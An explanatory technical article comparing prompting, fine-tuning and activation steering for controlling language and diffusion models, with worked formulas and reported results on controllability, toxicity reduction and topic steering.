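# Steering the internal representations of language and diffusion models, compared with prompting and fine-tuning

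## Three ways to control a generative model

A generative model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text or images and then produces new text or images. The people who use or deploy one usually want some control over the output, such as its topic, its tone, the artistic style of a picture, or whether it contains insults or nudity. They can exert this control in three ways. Prompting changes the text that goes into the model. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the network computes. Steering leaves the weights as they are and changes the activations, also called internal representations, which are the numbers the network computes at each layer while it processes an input. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares generation to a path through a landscape, where fine-tuning reshapes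 the land, prompting moves the starting point, and steering deflects the path.

Researchers have tried prompting, fine-tuning and steering on both language models and diffusion models. The two kinds of model work quite differently, so they have different internal representations to steer.

### How a language model produces text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, each vector has 1,600 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes this architecture, called a transformer. Each layer computes something from the vector at each position in the text and adds the result back to that vector. This running total is called the residual stream. Within a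 layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token it could write next. It picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

The residual stream is a convenient place to intervene because each layer adds to it rather than overwriting it. A vector added at layer 10 therefore remains in the sum that every later layer receives as input.

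### How a diffusion model produces an image

A text-to-image diffusion model works on the whole picture at once. It starts from random noise and removes some of it in each of many passes, the denoising steps, while a text prompt guides the result. The network learns to do this from images that its developers have spoiled on purpose. In the notation of Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized Attention Guidance*, slightly simplified, a clean image x₀ becomes a noisy image xₜ by the rule

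xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where ε is random noise and aₜ shrinks as the step number t grows. At aₜ = 0.64, for instance, the network receives 0.8 parts image and 0.6 parts noise. Its task in training is to estimate ε. Once it does that well, it can start from nothing but noise, estimate the noise, take part of it away, and go on until a picture remains.

Denoising every pixel takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, noted that a diffusion model has to run between 25 and 1,000 times in sequence to produce one sample, and that producing 50,000 samples could take about five days on one graphics processor. Their method first shrinks the image with an encoder. A factor of 8, for example, reduces an image of 512 by 512 pixels to a grid of 64 by 64. The model does the denoising on this smaller grid,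 and a decoder expands the result to full size. Stable Diffusion, the family of image models used in much of the steering research, follows this design.

The prompt enters through a text encoder, a separate network that turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, one per token. A mechanism called cross-attention then carries these vectors into the denoising network. Each location in the image supplies a query (Q), each token of the prompt supplies a key (K) and a value (V), and the layer computes

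softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The layer compares the query at a location with every token's key, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the tokens' values. The length of the vectors, d, is used only to keep the numbers in range. At a location where a cat is taking shape, the token "cat" might get 70 per cent of the weight and "sofa" very little.

The denoising network in earlier versions of Stable Diffusion is a U-Net, which shrinks the grid stage by stage to a small, dense core and then expands it again, with shortcuts between stages of equal size. The U-Net has about 860 million parameters and the text encoder, CLIP, about 123 million, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). Another textbook, *Generative Models* (2026), places the attention blocks in the lower-resolution stages and notes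 that the highest-resolution stages often have none. More recent systems replace the U-Net with a transformer that treats image patches as tokens. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux join text and image tokens into one sequence but use separate weights for each type, as *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) notes. To steer an image model, an experimenter chooses a denoising step in addition to the layer and position chosen for a language model.

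### Prompting, and guidance for images

A prompt for a language model can be a plain request, a few worked examples followed by a question, or a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before everything the user writes. Prompting works best on instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. A base model lacks that training and only continues text. Prompting needs no training, but Ostermann and colleagues note that small changes to the wording or the order of the examples can change the result.

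Image models also respond to prompts, but they often mishandle negation. Guo and Du (2025) observe in *VSF* that a request for a scientist who is not wearing glasses will often produce glasses, sometimes more often than a request for just a scientist. Users work around this with a negative prompt, a second text that lists what to leave out of the image. Negative prompts depend on a technique called guidance, which is also the usual way to control how strongly an image model follows its prompt.

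Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network to estimate the noise both with and without a description of the image, simply by leaving the description out at random during training. When generating, they ran the network both ways and exaggerated the difference:

guided estimate = (1 + w) · (estimate with prompt) − w · (estimate without prompt)

If the network estimates a value of 0.6 with the prompt and 0.5 without it, then w = 2 gives 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.8. The guided value lies beyond both estimates, in the direction the prompt shifted them. Raising w makes each image cleaner and more typical of its description, but makes the images less varied as a set. Users later found that they could replace the estimate without a prompt with the estimate for an unwanted description. The formula subtracts that estimate, which pushes the image away from the description.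 Most software implements negative prompts this way.

Guidance needs two runs of the network per step, which doubles the running time. It also fails on models compressed to work in one to eight steps, because the two estimates are too far apart for the subtraction to make sense. It is also not very reliable at hard removals. Guo and Du built a test of 200 prompt pairs in which the unwanted item is an essential part of the wanted one, such as a bicycle without wheels. Ordinary guidance scored 0.300 for leaving the item out. Their own method, which reverses the sign of the negative prompt's values inside the attention layers, scored 0.420, or 0.545 at a stronger setting.

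### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Developers fine-tune a model by training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. The examples may be answers to imitate, or people's judgements about which of two answers is better. The change applies to every later use of the model, without any addition to the prompt. But full fine-tuning adjusts billions of weights, needs substantial hardware, and can damage abilities that the new examples do not exercise, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

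LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the usual cheap version. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains only a small addition to it:

W′ = W + ABᵀ

*On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) gives the example of a rank-8 LoRA on a model whose internal vectors have 4,096 entries. A and B are then each a table of 4,096 rows and 8 columns, with 65,536 numbers in total. A square weight matrix of the same width has about 16.8 million, so the LoRA trains about 0.4 per cent as many. It needs so few because its update can change what the matrix does along only eight directions, which is enough for many purposes. LoRAs are also common in image generation, where *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) lists them, alongside other small trained add-ons for style and structure, as the standard means of control.

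### Steering

The basic steering rule is short:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, α is the steering strength, and h′ is what the next layer receives. Everything else in the model runs as before. A positive α pushes the output towards the property that v represents, and a negative α pushes it away.

The simplest way to obtain v is a difference of means. An experimenter averages the model's activations over examples that have a property and subtracts the average over examples that lack it. Suppose a layer's activation had only three numbers, averaging (1, 4, 2) for cheerful sentences and (1, 1, 2) for neutral ones. Then v = (0, 3, 0), so cheerfulness in this toy model is represented by the second number. If the activation partway through a new sentence is (2, 0, 1), steering with α = 0.5 adds (0, 1.5, 0), and the next layer receives (2, 1.5,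 1). With α = −0.5, it would receive (2, −1.5, 1).

Adding the full vector can overshoot. In the toy example, a sentence that is already cheerful, with 4 in the second place, moves to 7, which is well past the cheerful average and perhaps past any value the later layers received in training. Rodríguez and colleagues object to constant shifts in general because the same shift moves some activations to the target and others past it. The rule also relies on the empirical claim that a property corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in activation space, which may hold better for some properties than for others.

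Real steering vectors have thousands of entries, and researchers differ on which activations to subtract to compute them. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used pairs of texts with the same multiple-choice question, one with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and one with the letter of the opposite answer. Averaging the differences over the pairs gives the same vector as subtracting the two averages. Pairing helps because the two texts differ in a single token, so the subtraction cancels most of what is unrelated to the behaviour. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) subtracts the average over a sample of training text from the average over a target collection, so nobody has to write opposite examples. Other methods train the vector like a model weight, or take it from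 a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

Guidance and steering overlap. Ordinary guidance changes the network's final estimate and leaves its inner layers alone. Chen and colleagues apply the same arithmetic inside the network. At each attention layer, they compute one output for the wanted prompt and one for the unwanted prompt, then push the first away from the second. This amounts to steering with a vector computed anew for each image. An earlier method, which subtracts the unwanted output without limiting the result, broke images on Flux-Schnell even at low strength in their comparison. Their method caps the size of the pushed activations and then blends them with the originals. It worked on models that generate images in one to eight steps, where ordinary guidance fails. Apparently, a push in the right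 direction can still ruin an output if its size isn't limited.

### Where the technique came from

Steering is older than today's models. Around 2016, researchers using generative adversarial networks, then the leading image generators, could add a "smile" vector to a face. In 2017, others found a single unit in a text model that tracked sentiment, and they could make the model write positive or negative reviews by fixing that unit's value.

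For diffusion models, this line of work begins with Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*. They kept a trained model's weights frozen and changed the activations at the core of its U-Net, which they named h-space. A given change had much the same effect on different images, larger changes had larger effects, and changes for different attributes could be added together. Finding the directions still required an optimisation procedure that used text descriptions. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, showed that a difference of means was enough. They generated pictures with a model of faces, used a classifier to pick those with and without an attribute, and subtracted one group's average core activations from the other's at every denoising step.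 A direction for smiling stabilised after a few labelled examples, while the same method applied to the initial noise took more than 200. These models generated faces without a text prompt, so the experiments do not show how steering would compare with a good prompt.

Work on text followed in August 2023, when Turner and colleagues published activation addition. They ran a model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one set of activations from the other at one layer. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it while the model processed a user's text. With this steering, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. With a wedding vector added at the best layer, GPT-2-XL produced wedding-related words in over 90 per cent of its completions, compared with about 2 per cent without steering. One pair of prompts is a small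 sample, though, and that December Panickssery and colleagues published contrastive activation addition, which uses hundreds of pairs. They applied it to the chat versions of Llama 2 and to seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (accepting correction from developers). Later papers often cite this work as Rimsky and colleagues (2024).

### What people hoped for, and how to check it

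Steering is attractive because a steering vector takes minutes to compute from a modest number of examples, needs no training, can be removed completely, and has an adjustable strength. Turner and colleagues also hoped that steering could produce outputs that no prompt would. In their thought experiment, a model is trained to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. It may well contain the machinery for both eloquence and mathematics, but perhaps no prompt will make it write eloquent mathematics, because its training data never combined the two. Steering both sets of activations at once might produce it. Ostermann and colleagues, who reviewed the published evidence, rate steering as precise, efficient and easy to reverse, but with weaker guarantees overall, and they describe their ratings as indicative.

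Whether an experiment supports these hopes depends on four things: whether the output reached the target, whether the operator could set the strength of the control, what else changed, and how much data, computing and access to the model the control required.

A person or an automated measure has to judge whether the output has reached the target. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 10 for the behaviour in question, while Haas and colleagues used CLIP, which can score how well a picture fits a description. The wedding result relies on a list of words, which would also give a high score to a model that only repeated "bride". Formal controllability requires reaching the target from any starting point, so success from a few convenient prompts is a weaker result.

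Control over strength is well calibrated when the amount of a property in the output closely follows the amount the operator asked for. The multiplier α does not guarantee this. It has no natural upper limit, and its meaning depends on how long v is compared with the activations around it, so values of α from different experiments are not directly comparable. Equal steps in α can also have unequal effects. When Panickssery and colleagues steered the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat on corrigibility, a multiplier of +1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, while −1 lowered it only to 0.45. On sycophancy, the multiplier had little effect, and +1 and −1 both lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63, to 0.60 and 0.56 respectively.

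Steering also has side effects. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers degraded the text, so they kept to a range in which it stayed readable. Within that range they saw no significant loss on a sample of 570 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. A vector can also change properties other than the intended one. In the face model of Haas and colleagues, the direction for glasses changed CLIP's score for glasses by 0.32, but its score for age by 0.68 and for gender by 0.66, presumably because glasses were correlated with age and gender in the training photographs. They corrected this by subtracting the part of the glasses direction that lay along the directions for other attributes. For example, if the direction for glasses were (3, 2, 0) and the one for age (0, 1, 0), the corrected version would be (3, 0, 0). After the correction, the effect was 0.38 on glasses, 0.13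 on age and 0.07 on gender, but the effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36.

Panickssery and colleagues computed a steering vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat on 1,000 examples in ten minutes on two. Steering took less compute to set up, but fine-tuning was still practical. The methods differ even less in the compute they need to run. Wu, who works on steering himself, complains that papers claim it needs little compute without calculating the difference. An instruction of a few hundred tokens also adds little computation compared with the long texts that models now process. He advises researchers to start with a prompt as the baseline.

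The need for access to the model's internals may be the more serious drawback. Prompting requires only a text interface. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out that steering requires modifying the model's hidden states at every generation step. Panickssery and colleagues had to alter the model's code, first to record activations and then to add the vector. A customer who can use a model only through its provider's text interface cannot do that. Turner and colleagues worked with GPT-2-XL, OPT and Llama 3, and Panickssery and colleagues with Llama 2, all of which have downloadable weights.

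## How far prompting alone controls a model

Steering is worth the extra effort only where prompting falls short, and that is hard to judge from ordinary use. A better prompt might have corrected a wrong output, and a prompt that worked in one conversation might have failed in another. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and power grids, offers ways to identify the limits of prompting, and several groups have applied it to generative models since 2023.

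The earliest work examined whether some prompt can produce a given output. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) defines a language model as controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some prompt makes the model produce it almost certainly. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) dropped the restriction to meaningful text and searched for prompts by computer. For each passage from Wikipedia, they looked for up to ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make a chosen target token the model's most likely continuation. On Falcon-7B, Llama-7B and Falcon-40B, they succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time when the target was the token that actually came next in the passage, and at least 85 per cent of the time when it was among the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely before the prompt was added. Sometimes four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely tokens the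 most likely.

Prompts can therefore strongly control the next token, at least when the prompt can be any string, including nonsense. The best algorithms for finding such prompts also use the model's gradients, which aren't available through a text interface. Most people write prompts in plain language and want a whole text or picture to have some property. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso et al., 2026) studied that situation.

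### What counts as control

They treat a conversation as a control system. It starts from an opening text, x₀. At each turn the user supplies an input u and the model produces an output xₜ. A scoring function h then turns the output into a measurement, yₜ = h(xₜ), such as its length in characters or its formality on a scale from 0 to 1. The reachable set contains every measurement that the user can obtain from a given opening after t turns:

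R(x₀, t) = { y : some inputs u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ give yₜ = y }

The controllable set contains the measured values that the user can obtain from every opening, so it is the overlap of all the reachable sets. A single unusual opening could leave it empty, so Cheng and colleagues use a looser version, the α-controllable set, which contains the values reachable from at least a share 1 − α of openings. For example, if the user can get a five-word sentence after three of four possible openings, a length of five words belongs to the α-controllable set for α = 0.25 but not for α = 0.1.

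Coverage is the fraction of the full range of measurements that lies in the controllable set. Which request a user should make depends instead on calibration, which Cheng and colleagues measure separately, by the correlation between requested and measured values and by the average gap between them.

Prompts and tokens are discrete, so a language model can produce only a countable set of formality scores, with gaps between them. Exact scores such as one third are unnecessary, so the test allows a tolerance, γ, and divides the scale into bins of that width. With γ = 0.1, a scale from 0 to 1 has ten bins.

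### How many conversations the test needs

These sets are far too complicated to compute from the weights, so Cheng and colleagues estimate them by sampling. They pick an opening at random, run many conversations from it with randomly chosen requests, and record which bins the outputs fall into. They repeat this for other openings and keep the bins that appeared for every opening.

Two bounds determine how much sampling is enough. The first gives the number of conversations per opening, m. The experimenter chooses a small probability p and ignores any bin that the outputs hit less often than that. A bin with probability p or more escapes all m samples with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With N bins, the chance of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below a chosen limit δ_R, the experimenter needs

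m ≥ log(δ_R / N) / log(1 − p)

and in any case no fewer than N samples.

The second bound gives the number of openings, k. A bin that is reachable from less than a share 1 − α of openings should not be in the result. It survives k random openings with probability below (1 − α)ᵏ. If ε is the amount of wrongly included material that the experimenter will accept, and δ_C the acceptable risk of exceeding it, then

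k ≥ log(ε · δ_C) / log(1 − α)

With 10 bins, p = 0.05, α = 0.1, ε = 0.1, δ_C = 0.05 and δ_R = 0.001, the first formula gives log(0.0001) / log(0.95) ≈ 179.6, so each opening needs 180 conversations. The second gives log(0.005) / log(0.9) ≈ 50.3, so the test needs 51 openings, or 9,180 conversations in all.

δ_R has to be small because the final result is sound only if the estimates for all 51 openings are. The overall confidence is (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)ᵏ, here 0.95 × 0.999⁵¹, or about 90 per cent. With δ_R = 0.05, each opening would need only 104 conversations, but the confidence would be 0.95 × 0.95⁵¹, about 7 per cent. Rarer outputs require many more conversations. Lowering p from 0.05 to 0.01, to cover something a model does once in a hundred conversations, raises the requirement from 180 conversations per opening to 917.

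The bounds assume only that the measurements lie in a limited range. Cheng and colleagues checked them on Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, using 10,000 responses to approximate the true value and repeating the estimate 200 times for one opening. The recommended 104 samples met the guaranteed 95 per cent confidence, and about 40 would have been enough.

The second step, however, is stricter than the definition, because it keeps a value only if every sampled opening led to it. Suppose a value is reachable from 95 per cent of openings. It belongs in the controllable set for α = 0.1, but the chance that all 61 random openings used in the experiments lead to it is 0.95⁶¹, or about 4 per cent. The estimate is certain to include every value that belongs in the set only when α = 0, though Cheng and colleagues write that it always does. Low coverage in their results can therefore mean that only a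 few openings failed. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) describe a less strict version, which keeps any value that a large enough share of the sampled openings can reach.

### Formality and other properties of text

The main text experiment used three instruction-tuned models with three to four billion parameters: SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. The models had to write a story with a given percentage of formality, and a separate neural network scored the answer. If the score was off, an automatic reply told the model whether it had been too formal or too informal and gave the requested and measured percentages. Each conversation ran for up to five turns. Another model wrote the openings, which had nothing to do with formality. For 95 per cent confidence, Cheng and colleagues ran 204 conversations for each of 61 openings, a total of 12,444 for each model and type of prompt.

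According to Amo Alonso and Pavone, none of the three models covered the full range of formality within five turns when given a plain request, and all leaned towards formal text. Gemma3-4B covered barely half the range. When the first request included five examples, from "hey man how's it goin" at 0 per cent to "Kind sir, please make your way to the terrace" at 100, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the full range by the fifth turn, while SmolLM3-3B covered 57 per cent of it. Qwen3-4B was the best calibrated, with a median error of 0.09. Five examples and a single turn gave wider coverage than five turns of feedback without examples for Qwen and Gemma, but narrower coverage for SmolLM3.

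Feedback often made the score overshoot the target, especially in Qwen and Gemma with examples. The published conversations with Qwen3-4B give some idea of what happened. The model tended to pick the example nearest to the request and change a few words. When asked for 25.65 per cent, it complained of being tired of the weather, much like the 25 per cent example, and scored 12.27. One correction brought the score to 25.24. When asked for 96.31 per cent, it scored 99.72, and after four corrections it was still at 99.64, with its last answer identical to its second. This miss was within the tolerance, so it didn't reduce coverage, but the feedback had clearly stopped helping.

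Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, all prompted without examples, larger models covered more of the formality scale. Calibration improved most between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and changed little beyond 4 billion. Even the 14-billion-parameter model had an average error of about 0.25, compared with 0.33 for outputs chosen uniformly at random. The 4-billion-parameter model had a far lower error when given five examples, so examples helped more than size on this task. One reason may be that "twenty-five per cent formal" has no agreed meaning, and examples give the model some idea of the scale.

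Cheng and colleagues ran three more text tasks: writing a string of 1 to 10 characters, writing a sentence with an average word length between 2 and 10 letters, and producing an even or odd number. The table gives coverage after five turns with five examples. The first figure is for models that always pick the most likely token, and the figure in brackets is for models that pick tokens at random according to their probabilities.

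| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 0.57 (0.68) | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) |
| String length | 0.40 (0.40) | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.80 (0.80) |
| Average word length | 0.18 (0.51) | 0.07 (0.09) | 0.61 (0.64) |
| Even or odd number | 0.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.50 (1.00) |

Success on one task did not reliably predict success on another. Qwen3-4B covered the whole formality scale but only 7 per cent of the range of word lengths, where it resorted to stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". The prompt may be partly responsible, because four of its five examples average between 3 and 4 letters per word, and the fifth, "Stop redistribution!", is labelled 10 although its words average 9.

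The last row shows how fragile the coverage figure is. SmolLM3-3B usually gave an even or odd number as asked, but its coverage was zero because, for each answer, it failed from at least one of the 61 openings. With random sampling, its coverage rose to 1.00, although its answers matched the requests less well. Coverage counts any hit, including one the user did not ask for, so it needs to be read together with calibration.

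### Counts, positions and colours in images

In the simpler image experiments, Cheng and colleagues gave four diffusion models, including two versions of Flux, one prompt per image, with no feedback or earlier conversation. Because every test began from an empty starting point, the results show which outputs are reachable from there, but not whether they remain reachable from other starting points.

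In the first test, each prompt asked for between 0 and 20 objects of one kind on a white background, and an object detector counted the result. The test covered 80 kinds of object. The best model, FLUX-s, had an average error of 3.52 objects for the median kind, compared with about 7 for random guessing between 0 and 20. The correlation between the requested and counted numbers was above 0.9, so asking for more objects produced more, but not the right number. Some of the error may come from the detector, since crowded pictures are hard to count. Results also varied widely with the kind of object.

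Position was harder to control. Each prompt specified an object in one of the four corners or in the centre, but the models tended to put it in the centre regardless. FLUX-s could produce all five positions, but often not the one specified.

Prompting worked worst for colour saturation. Images from FLUX-s and SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, covered the whole range from grey to vivid, but their saturation had a correlation below 0.1 with the percentage requested. A user could get any saturation by generating enough images and choosing among them, but not by asking for it in the prompt. A numerical setting that acts inside the model would be most useful for a property like this, if its effect were regular.

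### What the gaps mean

These results show that prompting is a baseline with gaps in its coverage, but they do not establish its limits, because the guarantees hold only for the openings, requests and scorer used in each test. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some input does produce text at each end of the formality scale. A gap therefore means that the tested way of asking failed, and a better prompt might succeed. Amo Alonso and Pavone overstate their result when they write that no permitted sequence of inputs can push Gemma3-4B into the rest of the range, because their sampling ignores outputs with a probability below 5 per cent and they tried only one template for the request.

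All the language models were small as well. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts on larger ones, including Llama3.3-70B and GPT-4.1, and also measured side effects, which GenCtrl does not. The models had to rewrite texts to change some of four properties (reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length) and leave the rest alone. In this paper, "steerability" means control by prompt, not steering of activations. The paper represents each text as a point in a space with one axis per property, scaled from 0 to 1. It splits a model's error into miscalibration, the part along the requested direction, and side effects, the part at right angles to it.

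Suppose a text has formality 0.2 and difficulty 0.3, and the user wants formality 0.6 with the same difficulty. The model returns a text with formality 0.5 and difficulty 0.6. Formality rose by 0.3 instead of the requested 0.4, so the miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Difficulty also rose by 0.3, when it should have stayed the same. Dividing that unrequested change by the total distance moved, √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42, gives a side-effect score of about 0.71.

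The best model in the main comparison, Llama3.3-70B, had a median side-effect score of 0.718, which means that a typical rewrite changed the other properties about as much as the requested ones. Median miscalibration did fall with model size, from 0.667 for Llama3.1-8B to 0.455 for Llama3.1-70B. Some of the remaining miscalibration is expected, because the prompts used words such as "slightly" and "much", which a model may reasonably interpret differently from the experimenters.

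Chang and colleagues tried giving more specific instructions, asking for an explanation of the edits first, and explicitly ordering the model to change nothing else, but these prompts made little difference. Generating many answers and keeping the best did work, so the models were able to produce better rewrites, but this takes many times the computation. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on a simpler version of the task with two properties did about as well as choosing the best of 128 answers, but still left side effects. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so stronger recent models may have smaller gaps.

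The same test could in principle apply to steering, because the input u in GenCtrl can be any setting that affects the output, including a steering strength. In an image model, a continuous strength could fill the gaps left between individual prompts. However, Cheng and colleagues tested only prompts. Amo Alonso and Pavone also reported results only for prompts when they returned to the test in November 2026, though they discuss steering that adjusts its own strength by feedback. They suggest that steering may have an advantage because the controller can read the model's internal state and use it to set the size of the change.

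*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt can produce. Turner and colleagues hoped that steering could also produce outputs that no prompt can, but the proof does not establish this, because two different internal states can lead to the same text. It also leaves open how close a prompt could come to matching the steered activations.

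Direct comparisons have so far favoured prompting when the request is specific. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares prompts with steering vectors for personality, sentiment and language features, at three levels from general to detailed. Prompting had a combined score of about 3.0 at every level, and adding examples improved it. Steering could match or beat prompting at the most general level but fell well behind at the other two, and the gap grew as requests became more detailed. Vectors trained on data did better than those computed as a plain difference of means, but still worse than prompts overall.

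## One steering method applied to both text and images

Steering with a difference of means shifts an activation by the same amount whatever its value. Activation Transport instead varies the shift with the activation's value. Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple released the method in 2024 and presented it at a conference in 2025. They describe it as the first steering method that works on both language and diffusion models, and they used much the same procedure on both.

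### Matching whole distributions

The method needs a set of source examples and a set of target examples. To make a model less toxic, an experimenter uses toxic sentences as the source and harmless ones as the target. The harmless sentences need not be rewrites of the toxic ones. The model processes every sentence, and the experimenter averages each activation over the sentence's tokens. This gives each activation one value per sentence, and therefore one distribution of values for the source and another for the target. The experimenter then looks for a function that turns the first distribution into the second.

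Optimal transport theory studies how to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. For single numbers, the exact solution is to replace each source value with the target value of the same rank. Storing full rankings for every activation would take too much memory, so Rodríguez and colleagues fit a straight line instead, T(a) = ωa + β. They sort the source and target values, pair them by rank, and choose the ω and β that minimize the squared error. They call this version Linear-AcT.

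The solution is the usual one for fitting a line. With mₐ and m_b as the averages of the sorted source values aᵢ and target values bᵢ,

ω = Σ(aᵢ − mₐ)(bᵢ − m_b) / Σ(aᵢ − mₐ)²  and  β = m_b − ω·mₐ

Suppose an activation takes the values 1, 2 and 3 on the source examples and 2, 5 and 8 on the target examples. The averages are 2 and 5, and the deviations from them are −1, 0, 1 and −3, 0, 3. So ω = 6/2 = 3 and β = 5 − 3 × 2 = −1, which gives T(a) = 3a − 1. This turns 1, 2 and 3 into 2, 5 and 8. A difference of means would add 3 to each value and give 4, 5 and 6, which have the right average but only a third of the spread.

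Anyone implementing the method should use the formula from the conference version. The November 2024 preprint by Rodríguez and colleagues puts the target deviations in the denominator, where least squares requires the source deviations. In the example, the preprint's formula would give a slope of 6/18, or one third, and turn 1, 2 and 3 into about 4.7, 5 and 5.3.

The strength λ blends the old value with the new one:

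T(a, λ) = (1 − λ)·a + λ·T(a)

λ sets how far the activation moves toward its target value, from no change at λ = 0 to the full distance at λ = 1. For example, an activation of 3 with a target of 8 becomes 5.5 at λ = 0.5.

Each layer's output depends on the layers before it, so Rodríguez and colleagues fit the lines in order. They fit the first layer's lines, switch them on, run the examples again to get the next layer's new inputs, and repeat until the last layer. Fitting in order made little difference in a toxicity test on Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, where 0.56 per cent of outputs were toxic with lines fitted in order and 0.65 per cent with lines fitted all at once. That gap is smaller than the variation between runs.

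A fitted line can be very inaccurate outside the range of the examples. In the example above, it would change an activation of 10 to 29, although no source value exceeded 3 and no target value exceeded 8. When removing a property, Rodríguez and colleagues therefore change only values within the range observed on the source examples. They drop this limit when adding a property.

Linear-AcT also adjusts each activation separately, using a straight line with positive slope, so it cannot change how strongly two activations in the same layer correlate. If toxic and harmless sentences differ mainly in which activations are high together, the method can match the distribution of each activation and still miss the difference.

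### Older methods as special cases

Many earlier steering methods also apply a linear function to each activation, but with the slope or the shift fixed in advance. Two, Det-zero and AurA, act only on neurons that distinguish source from target examples. Another, inference-time intervention (ITI), trains a linear classifier to separate source from target activations, then shifts activations perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The table is based on the comparison by Rodríguez and colleagues.

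| Method | Slope ω | Shift β | Adjustable strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Det-zero | 0 | target average | no |
| Activation addition | 1 | difference between two prompts | multiplies the shift |
| Contrastive activation addition | 1 | difference of means | multiplies the shift |
| ITI | 1 | direction from a classifier | multiplies the shift |
| AurA | below 1 for neurons that detect toxicity | 0 | no |
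| Mean-AcT | 1 | difference of means | blends old and new |
| Linear-AcT | fitted | fitted | blends old and new |

Mean-AcT is the paper's own simplified version, used to represent all the difference-of-means methods. When ω = 1, its blend (1 − λ)a + λ(a + β) simplifies to a + λβ, the ordinary steering rule, so λ is the same setting as the older methods' multiplier. It is presented as an advantage because it runs from 0 to 1 while the older multipliers have no upper limit, but an operator can raise either one above 1. The bounded scale is more meaningful for Linear-AcT, where λ = 1 is the point at which the distributions should match. Experiments can check whether the best results occur there.

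### Toxicity, topics and truthfulness in text

The toxicity test used Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B. Each model continued 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw out toxic text, and a separate classifier checked the continuations for toxicity. To look for side effects, Rodríguez and colleagues measured each model's MMLU score and its perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. For every method, they tried several layers and strengths and reported the least toxic setting that raised perplexity by less than one point.

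Linear-AcT reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.17 to 0.56 per cent on Gemma2-2B and from 5.80 to 1.35 per cent on Llama3-8B. MMLU scores fell from 53.1 to 51.3 on Gemma and from 65.3 to 64.5 on Llama. ITI reduced the toxic share to 0.74 per cent on Gemma and 1.60 per cent on Llama, with slightly smaller losses on MMLU. On Gemma, the two methods differed by about two toxic continuations in a thousand. Activation addition had almost no effect.

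Mean-AcT reduced toxicity just as well as Linear-AcT, to 0.54 and 1.38 per cent, and it harmed Gemma's perplexity less. The fitted slope, the method's main novelty, therefore made no difference to toxicity. Most of the result must come from what the two versions share, such as averaging over tokens and steering many layers at once. When Linear-AcT used only each sentence's last token instead of the average, toxicity on Gemma was even lower, but the MMLU score dropped from 51.9 to 48.5.

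The slope was more useful for adding a topic. For each of seven topics, including football, clouds and churches, the source was 700 sentences about other things and the target was 700 sentences that contained the topic. Gemma2-2B then continued "Once upon a time" at different steering strengths (λ), and an instruction-tuned Llama model judged whether each continuation referred to the topic. With Linear-AcT, the topic was most common at about λ = 1, appearing in 87 per cent of the sentences in the median case. At higher strengths, the text deteriorated and the topic became rarer. Mean-AcT peaked at λ ≈ 2.5 and ITI at about 5.

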